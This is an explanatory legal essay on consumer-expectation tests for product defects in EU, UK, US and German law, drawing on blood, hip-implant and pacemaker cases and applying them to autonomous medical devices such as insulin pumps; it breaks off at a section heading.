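# Consumer-expectation tests for product defects and their application to autonomous medical systems

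## Strict liability and the safety a person is entitled to expect

Product liability law lets a person injured by a product claim compensation from the business that made or supplied it. Across the European Union and the United Kingdom, and in much of the United States, this liability is strict, meaning the injured person must show that the product was defective but not that the maker was careless. In Europe and the UK, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. An older American test, which survives in some states, compares the product with what an ordinary consumer would expect of it. Both are known as consumer-expectation tests. The early cases concerned soda bottles and power tools, but courts must now apply the same tests to machines that make medical decisions.

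### What the injured person has to prove

Suppose a woman with diabetes wears an insulin pump while she sleeps. A sensor under her skin measures her glucose, a program works out how much insulin she needs, and the pump delivers it without a doctor choosing the dose. One night the program sets the dose far too high. Her blood sugar drops dangerously low, she has a seizure, and she suffers lasting brain damage.

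If she sues in negligence, she must show that someone owed her a duty of care, that they took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this lapse caused her injury. An engineer may have set the maximum dose too high, or the company may have tested the program on too few sleeping patients. If everyone took reasonable care and the pump overdosed her anyway, she loses. The manufacturer holds the evidence that would show which of these happened. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, counts this problem of proof among the burdens that strict liability removed for American claimants, since a product's designers usually held the evidence about its design.

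In strict liability the dispute is about the pump. As Hickinbottom (2016), in *Wilkes v DePuy International Limited*, an English judgment about a broken hip implant, put the contrast, negligence concerns what people did or failed to do, and strict liability concerns the state of the product itself. The EU's first law on the subject, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), or 1985 directive, requires the claimant to prove damage, a defect, and a causal link between the two. She does not have to explain why the product failed. Hickinbottom treated that point as settled, and it is worth a lot to someone whose injury came out of a program she cannot inspect. (In practice a claimant with no account at all of what went wrong may still struggle to persuade a judge that the product, and not her own body or behaviour, was the trouble.)

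Under strict liability, the maker of a pump that injures its user owes nothing if the pump was not defective. If it was defective, the maker can still avoid liability by proving one of several defences in the 1985 directive. One is that the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation. Another, the development risk defence, is that scientific and technical knowledge at that time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The claimant's own fault can also reduce or eliminate her award. A third party's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes, so a patient injured by a defective pump can recover the full sum from the maker even if a nurse also ignored an alarm.

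The patient can sue the manufacturer of the finished product, the maker of a defective component such as the glucose sensor, any company that sells the product under its own name, and the business that imported it. If she cannot identify the producer, she can sue whoever supplied the pump, unless that supplier names the producer or its own source within a reasonable time. Each liable party owes her the whole amount, and no contract can take away her right to claim. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity, and her right expires ten years after her particular pump went into circulation. Strict liability does not cover a doctor or hospital that merely uses a product, so a claim about their conduct normally has to be brought in negligence.

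It is less clear whether the firm that wrote the dosing program counts as a producer, because the 1985 directive defines a product as a movable thing and never mentions software. The EU has replaced it with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products*, which expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules.

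### From the ordinary consumer to the public at large

In the nineteenth century, the woman with the pump would probably have had no claim against the manufacturer. English and American courts let people sue a manufacturer only if they had a contract with it, a rule Clune traces to the English case *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842). New York dropped the requirement in 1916, but claimants there still had to prove negligence.

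In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), Justice Roger Traynor of the Supreme Court of California agreed with the result but wrote separately to argue that manufacturers should pay for injuries from defective products even if they had not been negligent, because they could foresee and deal with the hazards better than their customers could. The whole court accepted his view in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), where he reasoned that a product's presence on the market amounts to a promise that it will do its job safely.

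The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors that publishes influential summaries of American law called Restatements, took up the idea almost at once. Section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) makes a seller liable for any product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer", even if the seller took every possible care. Comment i to the section, reprinted in InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness*, explains that a product is unreasonably dangerous if its danger goes "beyond that which would be contemplated by the ordinary consumer", who knows what the community at large knows about such products. Good whiskey passes this test, although it makes people drunk and is especially dangerous to alcoholics, but whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fusel oil does not. Butter also passes, even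 though it may harm the arteries, unless it is contaminated with poisonous fish oil.

These examples all involve spoiled food and drink, and the formula works well for them because everyone knows roughly what butter is like. It works less well for a design that no ordinary buyer understands. Almost every state adopted section 402A within a few years, but many courts came to find the test vague in design cases. The Institute's next Restatement (1998) replaced it in those cases with the risk-utility test, which weighs a product's dangers against its benefits. By Clune's count, about half the states have since restricted or abandoned the consumer-expectation test.

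Europe adopted its own version of the idea in a 1985 directive, twenty years after section 402A. The Council of the European Communities thought liability without fault was the only adequate way to achieve a "fair apportionment of the risks inherent in modern technological production". Under Article 6, a product is defective if, in all the circumstances, it falls short of "the safety which a person is entitled to expect". The UK Parliament implemented this in section 3 of the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*, under which a product is defective if its safety is "not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". The 2024 directive keeps the Article 6 test and also treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires.

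### A legal entitlement

The American drafters wrote of what a consumer would *contemplate*, which sounds like a fact about people's minds. The Europeans wrote instead of what a person is *entitled* to expect, so a court has to judge what people have a right to.

In Article 6 of the 1985 directive, "a person" means the public generally, not the injured person. The article alone could be read either way, but the directive's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, refer to the safety that "the public at large" is entitled to expect. The British wording, "persons generally", makes this explicit in the provision itself. In the recitals to the 2024 directive, the European Parliament and Council also called for an objective analysis that does not depend on any particular person's entitlement.

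Hickinbottom went further in *Wilkes*. He held that the standard is the level of safety a person is entitled to expect "as a matter of law", not the level that members of the public generally think a product ought to have. The judge may take account of information that no patient considered. He borrowed an example from the manufacturer's barrister, in which a patient agrees to spinal surgery after a proper warning that it carries a 1% chance of paralysis. In the everyday sense, she doesn't expect to be paralysed. But she isn't entitled to expect that it won't happen, because she knew of the risk and accepted it.

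So a survey of users could not settle whether the insulin pump was defective. Even if nine in ten believed the pump could never overdose them, that belief would not entitle them to a pump that never does. Users who had become resigned to bad pumps would still be entitled to decent ones. The maker's opinion has no special authority either. A judge may find one serious overdose per ten thousand patients too many, even if the company sincerely thought it a good record.

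The law professor Jane Stapleton objected that the definition of defect is circular at best and empty at worst, because it relies on what a person is entitled to expect, which is what it ought to explain. This seems a fair criticism of the wording, and Hickinbottom, who quoted it, did not really dispute it. He answered that the legislators left the definition open on purpose, since one sentence had to cover electric heaters, cars and medicines. A 2003 report for the European Commission considered a tighter definition but did not recommend one, because it might restrict judges too much and decided cases were expected to clarify the existing wording. Hickinbottom observed in 2016 that no such body of cases had yet developed. The lack of cases matters little for a familiar product, but a new kind of machine has no settled practice to compare it against, so a judge has to choose a level of safety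 and give reasons for it.

### Safety and usefulness

A person is entitled to expect safety, and a product can badly disappoint its buyer without being unsafe. The Council of the European Communities stated explicitly that fitness for use is not the test of a defect. An insulin pump that won't switch on when first unpacked is worthless, but its owner's remedy is a refund under the contract of sale.

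The distinction between a product that is unsafe and one that merely fails to work is harder to maintain for medical products, because they often do harm by failing to work. A pump that stops silently at midnight endangers the patient because it is no longer working. The 2024 directive addresses one form of this problem. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, a court must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. The directive's example is a smoke alarm.

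A product's usefulness can also be a reason to tolerate some danger. No effective medicine is free of risk, Hickinbottom reasoned, so nobody can sensibly set the right level of safety for one without considering its benefits. He found the same reasoning in *Bogle v McDonald's Restaurants* (2002), in which people scalded by spilled drinks sued the restaurant chain. McDonald's could have removed the risk by serving its coffee cold, but people want hot coffee and know that it burns. There is an old dispute over how far European courts should weigh benefits when the directive refers only to safety. Santos Silva, Fairgrieve and colleagues trace it through the courts of several EU countries.

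### Three circumstances a court must consider

Article 6 tells a court to take all the circumstances into account and names three that it cannot leave out.

Presentation is everything the maker conveys about the product. If a stepladder is labelled as able to bear 150 kilograms, it has to bear that weight, whatever people might have guessed from its appearance. The British Act describes presentation in more detail than the directive, listing the marketing, the get-up, any mark on the product, and instructions and warnings.

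The safety a person is entitled to expect also depends on how the maker could reasonably expect the product to be used. Furniture makers know that people stand on kitchen chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may well be defective, even though it is made for sitting. But the 1985 directive disregards misuse that is unreasonable in the circumstances, so someone injured while using the same chair to prop up a car could not claim on that basis that it was defective.

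Another circumstance is the time when the product went into circulation. A court judges a car sold in 1985 without airbags by what people were entitled to expect of a car in 1985. Under Article 6, a product does not become defective merely because somebody later sells a better one. Using this date assumes that the maker finished the product and gave up control of it on a particular day. That is much less true of a pump whose manufacturer can rewrite the dosing program overnight than of a chair, which is partly why the 2024 directive has a longer list of circumstances.

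### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

American lawyers sort product defects into three kinds, and English judges use the same terms even when they doubt their value. Under the 1998 Restatement, a manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. For example, one insulin pump might have a cracked seal and leak extra insulin into its wearer. A design defect, such as a dosing program that overreacts to a single false reading, is present in every unit. The Restatement's test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A product has a warning defect when its instructions omit information that would have made it reasonably safe. The pump's manual might not mention that a common painkiller makes the sensor read too high.

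CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open American casebook, includes a Texas case that shows why it matters whether a defect is classed as one of manufacture or design. Tiburicio Ledesma's new Ford pickup lurched as he changed gear, and he hit two parked cars. The rear axle assembly had come apart. Ledesma argued that this caused the crash, while Ford argued that it resulted from the crash. The jury sided with Ledesma, eleven to one, and awarded him $215,380. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the judge had told the jury to look for a danger beyond what an ordinary user would contemplate, which is roughly the test in comment i, without asking whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications. The court reasoned that the jurors might therefore have found the design defective, and in Texas a design claim requires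 proof of a safer alternative. The court added that a malfunction alone is generally not enough and that the claimant must identify the specific defect. On that point, the woman with the pump would have an easier claim under English law than under Texas law.

Software defects are hard to place in these categories. Every copy of a program is identical, so a faulty pump cannot be compared with a sound one of the same model, which suggests a design defect. Yet a coding error also departs from what the engineers intended, which suggests a manufacturing defect. The choice between the two could decide the case in Texas but matters less in Europe, because neither the 1985 directive nor the British Act mentions the three kinds of defect. Hickinbottom also warned against turning any such classification into a rigid rule. He treated a product's conformity to its specification as one relevant circumstance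 among others.

### Autonomous medical systems

An autonomous medical system is a device or program that makes or carries out medical decisions without a clinician approving each one. Examples include insulin pumps, implanted defibrillators that detect a dangerous heart rhythm and deliver a shock, and programs that examine a photograph of the retina and report whether disease is present without a specialist looking at the picture. The term has no special legal force. The 2024 directive does not define it, and treats software as a product whether or not a human checks its output.

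Software that only advises a clinician is not autonomous. A program that marks a suspicious shadow on a chest scan, for example, leaves a radiologist to decide what the shadow is. A system is autonomous if it makes the decision in the individual case, regardless of how sophisticated it is. A defibrillator that follows a few fixed rules is therefore autonomous, while a large AI model that drafts treatment plans for a cancer specialist to accept or reject is not. A pump that sets each dose is also autonomous, even if a doctor prescribed it and set its target range, because the doctor does not approve the individual doses.

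Whether a system advises a clinician or acts alone affects both defect and causation. Hickinbottom treated a clinician's role between product and patient as relevant to the safety the public is entitled to expect, because the maker's warnings go to a professional who can weigh them and pass them on. The maker of advisory software will also usually argue that the doctor's decision, not the program's suggestion, caused the harm. Both arguments are weaker when the machine acts alone.

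Some products are hard to classify as either advisory or autonomous. Software is nominally advisory if a hospital requires a doctor to click "accept" on every result, but the doctor may have four hundred results to review in a morning. If the maker could foresee that busy doctors would accept results without checking them, a claimant could argue that a court should judge the software by that use. A chatbot that gives medical advice directly to a patient involves no clinician, although the patient still chooses whether to follow the advice. Most surgical robots are not autonomous, since a surgeon directs the instruments throughout.

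## Infected blood and hip implants in the English courts

Some products are dangerous however careful the maker is. A blood service cannot screen out a virus that nobody has identified, and an artificial hip sheds particles because its moving parts rub together. English judges have disagreed about whether this affects the level of safety that people are entitled to expect. In 2001 a High Court judge held that a court must ignore whether the producer could have avoided a danger, but two others held in 2016 and 2018 that a court may consider it. High Court judges do not bind one another, so the later decisions did not overrule the earlier one.

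### Blood that nobody could test

In *A & Others v National Blood Authority & Others*, Burton (2001) ruled on claims by 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfused blood or blood products. One claimant was a boy who received infected blood at seven, after a road accident, and later cleared the virus. Another was a woman who received it at 45 during routine surgery, developed cirrhosis and needed a liver transplant.

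Doctors had known since the 1970s that some donated blood carried an unidentified agent that caused hepatitis. They thought between 1% and 3% of British blood carried it. Researchers at the American company Chiron identified the virus in spring 1988, and details of a screening test came out a year later. The blood services in England and Wales introduced screening in September 1991, which almost eliminated infections from donated blood.

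The earliest infections covered by the Consumer Protection Act, which came into force on 1 March 1988, happened before there was a direct test for the virus. American blood banks had begun using two indirect tests in 1986, but the British services chose not to. One of these tests measured a liver enzyme that rises with hepatitis, but also with heavy drinking and obesity. The claimants argued that the blood was defective and that this was enough for liability, so they did not allege negligence.

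The blood authorities replied that nobody is entitled to expect the impossible, and that patients could expect only that the service would take every reasonably available precaution. They also pointed out that they had a duty to supply hospitals, so they could not withdraw a risky product as a private company might.

Burton disagreed, reasoning that patients have expectations about the blood, not about the tests behind it. Doctors knew of the risk but mentioned it only if patients asked, and patients very rarely asked. The public had therefore never accepted the risk of infection as drinkers accept the risks of alcohol. He held that people were entitled to expect blood free from infection, so the infected bags were defective. The development risk defence did not help the authorities, because they knew of the danger even though they could not tell which bags carried it.

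### The case for ignoring avoidability

The drafters of the 1985 directive wanted to spare injured people the job of proving carelessness. Burton thought claimants would gain little if they had to prove instead which tests a blood service could have run, how early, and at what cost. In case an appeal court took a different view of the law, he heard about twenty days of evidence on what the authorities might have done, and he found the exercise very hard to distinguish from a negligence trial. The authorities' barrister had carefully asked what precautions the public could expect, rather than whether the authorities had acted reasonably. Burton adapted the American senator Huey Long's remark about ducks, saying that if something looks like fault and quacks like fault, it is fault. He compared one version of the barrister's question with a 1956 House of Lords statement of an employer's duty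 of care and saw hardly any difference.

Burton also relied on the directive's structure. Its development risk defence is narrow, because producers must prove it and it does not cover known dangers. If unavoidable dangers did not count as defects, producers would have a much wider excuse, which would cover known dangers and which the injured person would have to disprove. Producers would have this excuse even in Finland and Luxembourg, which had chosen not to allow the development risk defence at all. Article 6 also lists the circumstances that matter most, and Burton thought its drafters would have mentioned something as important as avoidability if they had wanted courts to consider it.

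His rule can also hurt claimants. Suppose a company sells a saw with a warning about its exposed blade, and a guard would have cost pennies. Unless a rival already sells a guarded saw, the injured buyer cannot use the cheap guard to prove a defect, because what the maker could have done is irrelevant whichever side raises it. Burton accepted this consequence. A claimant can still argue in negligence that the maker should have chosen a safer design, but she must then prove fault.

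### Standard and non-standard products

Burton divided products into two kinds. A standard product is and performs as its producer intends. A non-standard product differs from the rest of its series in a way that makes it less safe and causes the injury. He classed an infected bag of blood as non-standard because about 99 bags in 100 were free of the virus, as the authorities intended.

The authorities objected that every bag carried the same risk, since blood is a natural material and nobody could tell a good bag from a bad one. Burton called this "a very philosophical approach". The same reasoning would excuse a tyre company if one tyre in a million burst because of a weakness in the rubber. He found support in a 1995 decision of the German Federal Court of Justice about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. The court readily found the bottle defective, although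 the company's checks met the latest technical standards and included seven separate inspections.

Under Burton's scheme, a judge compares a non-standard product with sound units of the same product and asks whether the public accepts that a few will be bad. Italy and Spain treated non-standard products as automatically defective. Burton did not go quite that far, but he expected most of these cases to be easy. A standard product has no better units of the same kind, so the judge compares it with other products on the market, taking account of its price and how it works.

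Burton excluded avoidability for both standard and non-standard products. Hickinbottom later read him as probably leaving the point open for standard products, but Burton had said expressly that his conclusion covered them. For non-standard products, Burton also excluded benefits to society, except when a judge was asking whether the public, if properly informed, does and should accept the risk.

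### The hip stem that broke

Anthony Wilkes, a builder and plumber, received an artificial left hip in January 2007. Three years later, the implant's steel stem snapped at the neck as he walked out of his kitchen. The manufacturer, DePuy, had cut a fine thread into the neck to stop ceramic balls from cracking when surgeons fitted them. Wilkes had a metal ball, which did not need the thread. His engineering expert calculated that, under a heavy test load, the stress at the bottom of the grooves would reach about 68% of the steel's breaking strength, compared with 18% for a smooth neck. The expert said a thicker neck or a gentler groove would have solved the stress problem.

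That is largely an argument about avoidability, and Hickinbottom was willing to consider it. He held that how easily a maker can reduce a risk may affect how much safety people are entitled to expect, but he doubted that examining this question on its own would often help with a medical implant. Changing one part of an artificial hip may make another part worse. A thicker neck, for example, might knock against the bone or force the surgeon to cut more of it away. The thread also let hospitals use one stem with either type of ball, and removed the chance that somebody would put a ceramic ball on a smooth neck, which could be disastrous. Hickinbottom accepted that these benefits might look fairly modest, but he weighed them against any extra risk.

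That risk was tiny. DePuy had sold nearly 133,000 stems of this generation and had received 26 complaints of fracture, six of them in the neck region. The reported fracture rate was therefore about 0.02% overall and less than 0.005% for the neck. (The judgment gives the overall figure as 0.195%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) Hickinbottom reasoned that many more stems would have broken if the stresses were as bad as the expert had calculated. Some fractures probably went unreported, but the calculation could be right only if a great many did.

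The stem had also passed the official fatigue test, in which a machine loads it five million times with up to 2.3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 230 kilograms. DePuy had tested it with up to 3.3 kilonewtons, and ran two of its six samples for ten million cycles. Hickinbottom gave this considerable weight, because regulators with full information and specialist knowledge had already judged the stem acceptably safe. He thought a claimant would find it hard to show that the public was entitled to expect more safety than that. Regulatory approval was powerful evidence for DePuy, but not a defence.

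Several other facts pointed the same way. The instructions for surgeons warned that stems could fail from fatigue, especially in heavy or active patients, and Wilkes weighed 123 kilograms. Other manufacturers sold stems with grooved necks. A fracture meant another operation, which is unpleasant but much less serious than a failure that kills. Hickinbottom concluded that the stem was not defective. (The replacement, a different model, also broke, in 2015.)

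Wilkes's barrister had tried to exclude the evidence about benefits by arguing that the stem was non-standard. DePuy's specification allowed the bottom of each groove to have a radius between 0.05 and 0.1 millimetres. Nobody knew the radius on Wilkes's stem, but it might have been near the lower limit while others were near the upper one. The barrister argued that Burton's scheme would then require the judge to ignore the design's benefits. Hickinbottom called the exercise of classifying the stem arid. If a product is out of specification, the benefits of a sound one will probably count for little, but he saw no reason to make that a rule.

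### Metal debris from 312 patients' hips

Andrews (2018) took the same approach in a much larger case, *Gee & Ors v Depuy International Ltd*. The 312 claimants had 341 DePuy hips between them, each with a metal ball moving against a metal lining. Most older hips used a plastic lining, and surgeons were reluctant to give them to young, active patients who might wear them out. Surgeons hoped metal would last longer. The large ball, usually 36 millimetres across, was also less likely to slip out of its socket. But the metal surfaces shed particles, and in a small minority of patients the immune system reacted badly enough to damage the tissue around the joint. Surgeons then had to replace some or all of the hip.

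The claimants' main argument was that this tendency to shed harmful debris was itself the defect. Andrews thought the argument was too broad. Every artificial hip sheds some debris, and every hip with metal on both surfaces sheds metal, so on that argument all of them would be defective, whatever their design and however rarely they hurt anyone. Penicillin and aspirin can kill a few people who react badly to them, but that does not make every packet defective.

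She held that when a product always carries some risk, the defect is whatever raises the risk above the level that people are entitled to expect. DePuy's barrister illustrated this with a drug that has a 1% chance of causing a stroke when taken alone, but an 80% chance when taken with another drug. The drug is unsafe because of the combination, not because of the ordinary 1% risk.

Andrews accepted the claimants' fallback argument in principle. If they could prove that their hips were materially more likely to fail early than the hips patients would otherwise have received, that abnormal risk could be a defect. The EU Court of Justice had reasoned similarly about a series of unusually unreliable pacemakers.

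Andrews said that she would have had no objection to Burton's conclusion on avoidability and benefit if he had confined it to infected blood. She agreed that it did not matter how a virus got into the bag or whether anyone could have kept it out. She added that if a drug unexpectedly causes brain damage, neither the maker's inability to prevent this nor the good the drug might otherwise have done would help the maker. But she rejected a rule for every product. Suppose a new chemotherapy drug works better than its rivals but has a rare and serious side effect. A judge who ignored its greater effectiveness would compare it with the older drugs as if they all treated cancer equally well, and might call it defective for that reason alone.

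The metal hips were more stable, and surgeons could exchange the worn parts more easily. Andrews accepted that people might have to tolerate some additional risk of early failure in return for these benefits, but not a much greater one. She was also prepared to consider cost. She said that, in a suitable case, the public might not be entitled to a level of safety that was scientifically impossible, prohibitively expensive or uninsurable.

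She treated regulatory approval much as Hickinbottom had, but stressed that it matters only if the official standard covers the alleged danger. For example, a toy maker cannot answer a complaint about choking by proving that the toy is not poisonous.

### What people could expect in 2002

DePuy put its metal-lined hip on the British market in 2002. In 2012 the British Hip Society advised surgeons to stop using hips of this type outside approved research, and in 2013 DePuy announced that it would stop selling them. One of the company's own experts agreed that surgeons would have had no reason to use DePuy's hip in 2002 if they had known then what they knew by 2012. Andrews did not think this admission settled the case.

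She said that a court may use everything it now knows to decide how safe a product was, because otherwise nobody could win a claim about a danger that took years to appear. But it may not use later discoveries to raise the level of safety that people were entitled to expect when the product was first supplied. In 2002 surgeons generally expected an artificial hip to last at least ten years, and knew that some would fail sooner. Even if registries later showed that the older hips had done much better than anyone believed, that did not entitle patients in 2002 to expect the better record.

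The claimants had argued that people were entitled to a hip that was not materially worse than the alternatives, whether or not anyone knew at the time how they compared. A patient might well agree, since she wanted the safer hip whatever the published data showed. But a manufacturer's liability would then depend on facts about its competitors that nobody could have known, and Andrews thought the claimants' standard was too demanding.

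For the same reason, she would not compare the metal hips with better ones that came out later. She also refused to compare them with the other linings in DePuy's new range, which had no track record in 2002 either. Nobody was therefore entitled to expect one new lining to be as safe as another, although all of them had to reach a minimum level of safety. The fair comparison was with an established hip that had a metal ball and a conventional plastic lining.

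### Counting early failures

The claimants measured safety by how many hips needed revision, meaning the replacement of at least one part, within ten years. They could not simply count the revisions, because many patients had not yet had their hips for ten years and others had died. Their statistician used the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates the risk over successive short periods, using the patients still under observation in each.

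Suppose surgeons fit 1,000 hips and revise 10 of them in the first year, so 99% survive. If 800 are still under observation at the start of the second year and surgeons revise 16 of those, 98% survive that year. Multiplying 0.99 by 0.98 gives 97.02%, so the cumulative revision rate after two years is 2.98%. In practice, statisticians do this calculation day by day. The method assumes that patients who dropped out faced the same risk of revision as those who stayed.

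On this basis the National Joint Registry, which then covered England and Wales, gave DePuy's metal-lined hip a ten-year revision rate of 13.98%. Its figure for comparable hips with plastic linings was 4.18%. If those figures were right, the metal hips failed more than three times as often.

Andrews did not trust the comparison. The plastic-lined group included newer, tougher plastics, some of which reached the market after 2002, and nobody could separate them out. She preferred Swedish figures for hips fitted between 1994 and 2004, nearly all of them with the older plastic. Their ten-year revision rate was 8.3%. In earlier Swedish reports, the only ones available around 2002, the metal hips appeared to have done at least as well as the hips they were meant to improve on.

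DePuy's rate of 13.98% was about 5.7 percentage points higher than the Swedish rate of 8.3%. Both figures have a margin of error, and Andrews noted that the gap could be as small as four points if the Swedish rate was really 9.1% and DePuy's was 13.18%. She concluded that the claimants had not proved a materially greater risk.

The margins of error are not enough to support that conclusion. The two ranges do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Subtracting the most favourable ends of the ranges also exaggerates the uncertainty, and the usual calculation for two independent estimates puts the gap at roughly 4.5 to 6.8 points. The important question was whether nearly six additional operations per hundred patients were too many, and the trial produced no clear answer. The claimants refused to say how large a difference had to be. DePuy suggested that anything less than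 double the normal risk should not count. Andrews declined to set a figure, though she remarked that a hip with a 5% failure rate might be acceptable compared with one at 2.5%, while a drug that was 5% more likely to kill might not be.

She had better reasons for doubting the 13.98% figure itself. Only 540 hips in the registry data had a full ten years of follow-up, and the early records were patchy. After the British regulator issued guidance about metal hips in 2010, doctors watched patients who had them more closely than other patients. Some surgeons replaced parts as a precaution in hips that might have lasted for years, partly because DePuy's design made the operation fairly simple. A high revision rate could therefore reflect surgeons' caution as well as failing hips.

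Andrews added that the claim would still fail if the Swedish figures were unreliable too, because there would be nothing reliable to compare DePuy's hip with. This follows from the claimants' burden of proof, but it is rather hard on them, since they had no control over how registries recorded operations in the early 2000s.

The UK Supreme Court dealt with similar evidence in *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics* (2022), a Scottish appeal about another metal-on-metal hip. The parties had agreed on a test more generous to the patient, under which the hip had to be no less safe, apart from trivial differences, than the alternatives without metal on both surfaces. The patient relied on surgeons' concerns about metal hips, official warnings and the product's withdrawal from the market. The court held that the trial judge was entitled to find that the statistics, which did not prove that the hip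 was worse, outweighed this evidence. A recall or safety notice can therefore help a claimant, but it may not be enough if fuller data later undermine the concerns behind it. The court did not have to choose between the two views of avoidability.

### A German airbag

In 2009, the German Federal Court of Justice considered the avoidability question in a case about a car's airbags. The driver had steered onto the unpaved edge of the road. The jolts triggered the car's sensors, and the side airbags inflated although nothing had hit the car. He later had a stroke, which he blamed on the airbags.

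The court held that a design is defective if the maker left out a safety measure that was technically possible when it put the car on the market and could reasonably be required. What is reasonable depends on the size of the danger, production costs, buyers' habits and the balance of costs and benefits. If no reasonable measure would remove a danger, the maker must consider whether the product is useful enough to sell despite it. If the maker sells it, it must warn users about dangers they would not already know of. The court sent the case back for further findings on whether a safer system had been feasible.

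In Germany, avoidability matters in design cases, but it did not save the company whose bottle exploded. Burton had used the German word *Zumutbarkeit*, meaning what one can reasonably demand of somebody, for the reasoning he wanted to keep out of his court, whereas the Federal Court made that reasoning central to design cases. The airbag case was a design case because any other car of the same model would presumably have reacted to the same jolts in the same way.

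### Which view is better

Under both English views, a product can be defective even if nobody could have avoided the danger. Infected blood is defective under both, and a drug that unexpectedly causes brain damage probably is too. The views differ on whether the fact that a danger was unavoidable can ever help the producer's case.

Burton's view is strongest when a product helps almost everyone and badly injures a few. A blood service that knows roughly one bag in a hundred is infected can budget for compensation or insure against it. The patient who receives that bag can do neither, and if she has no claim, she bears a loss caused by a service that benefits everybody else. Her trial is also simpler if neither side may argue about alternative tests.

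On the other side, Article 6 refers to "all circumstances", which is hard to read as making an exception for avoidability. Judges also need some way to approve useful medicines that unavoidably harm a few people. Burton could often reach the same result, because he allowed judges to ask whether an informed public would accept the risk. The two views differ most when doctors knew of a danger and patients did not. Burton treated the doctors' knowledge as irrelevant, whereas Hickinbottom and Andrews would both consider what the maker told doctors.

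The later judges' reading of the text seems better than Burton's. But Burton was right that avoidability is burdensome to litigate, and neither of the later judges really solved that problem. Andrews asked courts to guard against reintroducing negligence, after a trial that had lasted more than three months.

### Identical copies of a program

Burton's distinction between standard and non-standard products works well for bags of blood and bottles of water, because one can differ from the next. Applied to software, it raises the same difficulty as the American distinction between manufacturing and design defects. If a coding error makes an insulin program double the dose, the injured patient's copy is standard if a judge compares it with the other copies, but non-standard if the judge compares it with what the producer intended. Burton's judgment gives no basis for choosing between the two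 comparisons.

Intention is even less help when a program has learned from examples instead of following written rules. The developers of a program that reads retinal photographs may want it to be right every time, while knowing that it will miss 4% of diseased eyes. One could call each missed case either a departure from what they intended or part of the performance they accepted.

A claimant who likened the four wrong answers in a hundred to infected bags would have a weak argument, because an infected bag contains something that the other bags lack, while the program is the same for all hundred patients. The patients differ, as they did with the metal hips, where their immune systems varied. The blood authorities argued that every unit carried the same risk. Burton dismissed this as philosophical, but it is literally true of software. His division would still help when one copy of the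 program really is different, for example because an update stopped halfway.

For most other errors, a court would probably have to compare the program's record with that of an alternative available at the time, as Andrews did. The claimant would need to know how many people had used that version of the program and how many it had harmed. If the maker replaces each version after a few months, there may never be enough data. Some failures are too obvious to need statistics, though. Andrews said that the owner of a fridge that explodes does not have to prove what caused the explosion, and a patient whose pump delivers fifty times her usual dose could argue the same.

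Claimants injured by software may also prefer the later judges' view of avoidability. In the blood case, the authorities tried to argue that the infection was unavoidable, because at first no test for the virus existed. With software, avoidability may instead help the patient, since a programmer can sometimes remove an error by changing one line. The patient could not use that fact to show that the program was defective under Burton's rule, but under Hickinbottom's she could argue that people are entitled to a program without a dangerous mistake that was so easy to correct.

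## Pacemakers and defibrillators at the EU Court of Justice

Doctors may remove a pacemaker that has never malfunctioned because others of the same model have failed. In *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH gegen AOK Sachsen-Anhalt* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a court can treat such a device as defective without proof of a fault in it, and that the maker must pay for the surgery if the patient needed it. The case concerned hardware, but the same reasoning may apply to software with thousands of identical copies.

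### Two warnings to doctors

The American company Guidant made the devices, and the firm that sold them in Germany later merged with Boston Scientific Medizintechnik. On 22 July 2005, Guidant warned doctors that a part used to seal two of its pacemaker models could gradually decay. The battery might then run down early, and the pacemaker might, without warning, stop stimulating the heart.

The German Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) gave the figures in its final pacemaker judgment, *Produkthaftung im Bereich der Medizintechnik* (2015). Guidant had sold 78,000 of the pacemakers, and about 28,000 were still in patients. None had reportedly failed before its 44th month of use, but the risk grew as the device aged. Guidant predicted that between 0.17% and 0.51% of the remaining devices would fail during their remaining working lives, and six months later it raised the estimate to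 between 0.31% and 0.88%. It had no test to identify which devices would fail. It advised doctors to consider replacing the pacemakers of patients who depended on them, and offered new ones for free.

A month earlier Guidant had sent out a warning about an implanted defibrillator. Holding a magnet over the device closes a switch that temporarily stops it from treating fast heart rhythms. Guidant had found that the switch could stick closed, in which case the defibrillator would not shock a patient with a deadly rhythm. According to the Federal Court's defibrillator judgment of the same date and title, Guidant had confirmed four such cases among 46,000 devices and suspected a fifth. The devices beeped when the switch closed, which had alerted patients or their doctors, and nobody had been harmed apart from needing a replacement. Guidant told doctors to turn off the magnet function so that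 a stuck switch would no longer block treatment.

### The insurers' claims

Two women, whom the courts called B. and W., had received their pacemakers in September 1999 and April 2000. Surgeons replaced both in autumn 2005. No expert examined the old ones, which no longer exist.

Under German law, the women's claims passed to AOK, their public health insurer. AOK sued for €2,655.38 for B. and €5,914.07 for W. These sums were a share of the cost of the first implantations, because the pacemakers had been removed before the end of their normal lifespan of 91 or 100 months.

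A man called F. had his defibrillator for eleven months before a hospital replaced it in March 2006. His insurer claimed just over €20,400, and an appeal court in Düsseldorf allowed €5,952.80 of it. The hospital had recorded a faulty magnetic switch, but the appeal court thought the possibility of that fault was enough, so it never decided whether F.'s switch was broken. The Federal Court therefore had to assume, in the maker's favour, that it was not broken.

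### How a sound device can be defective

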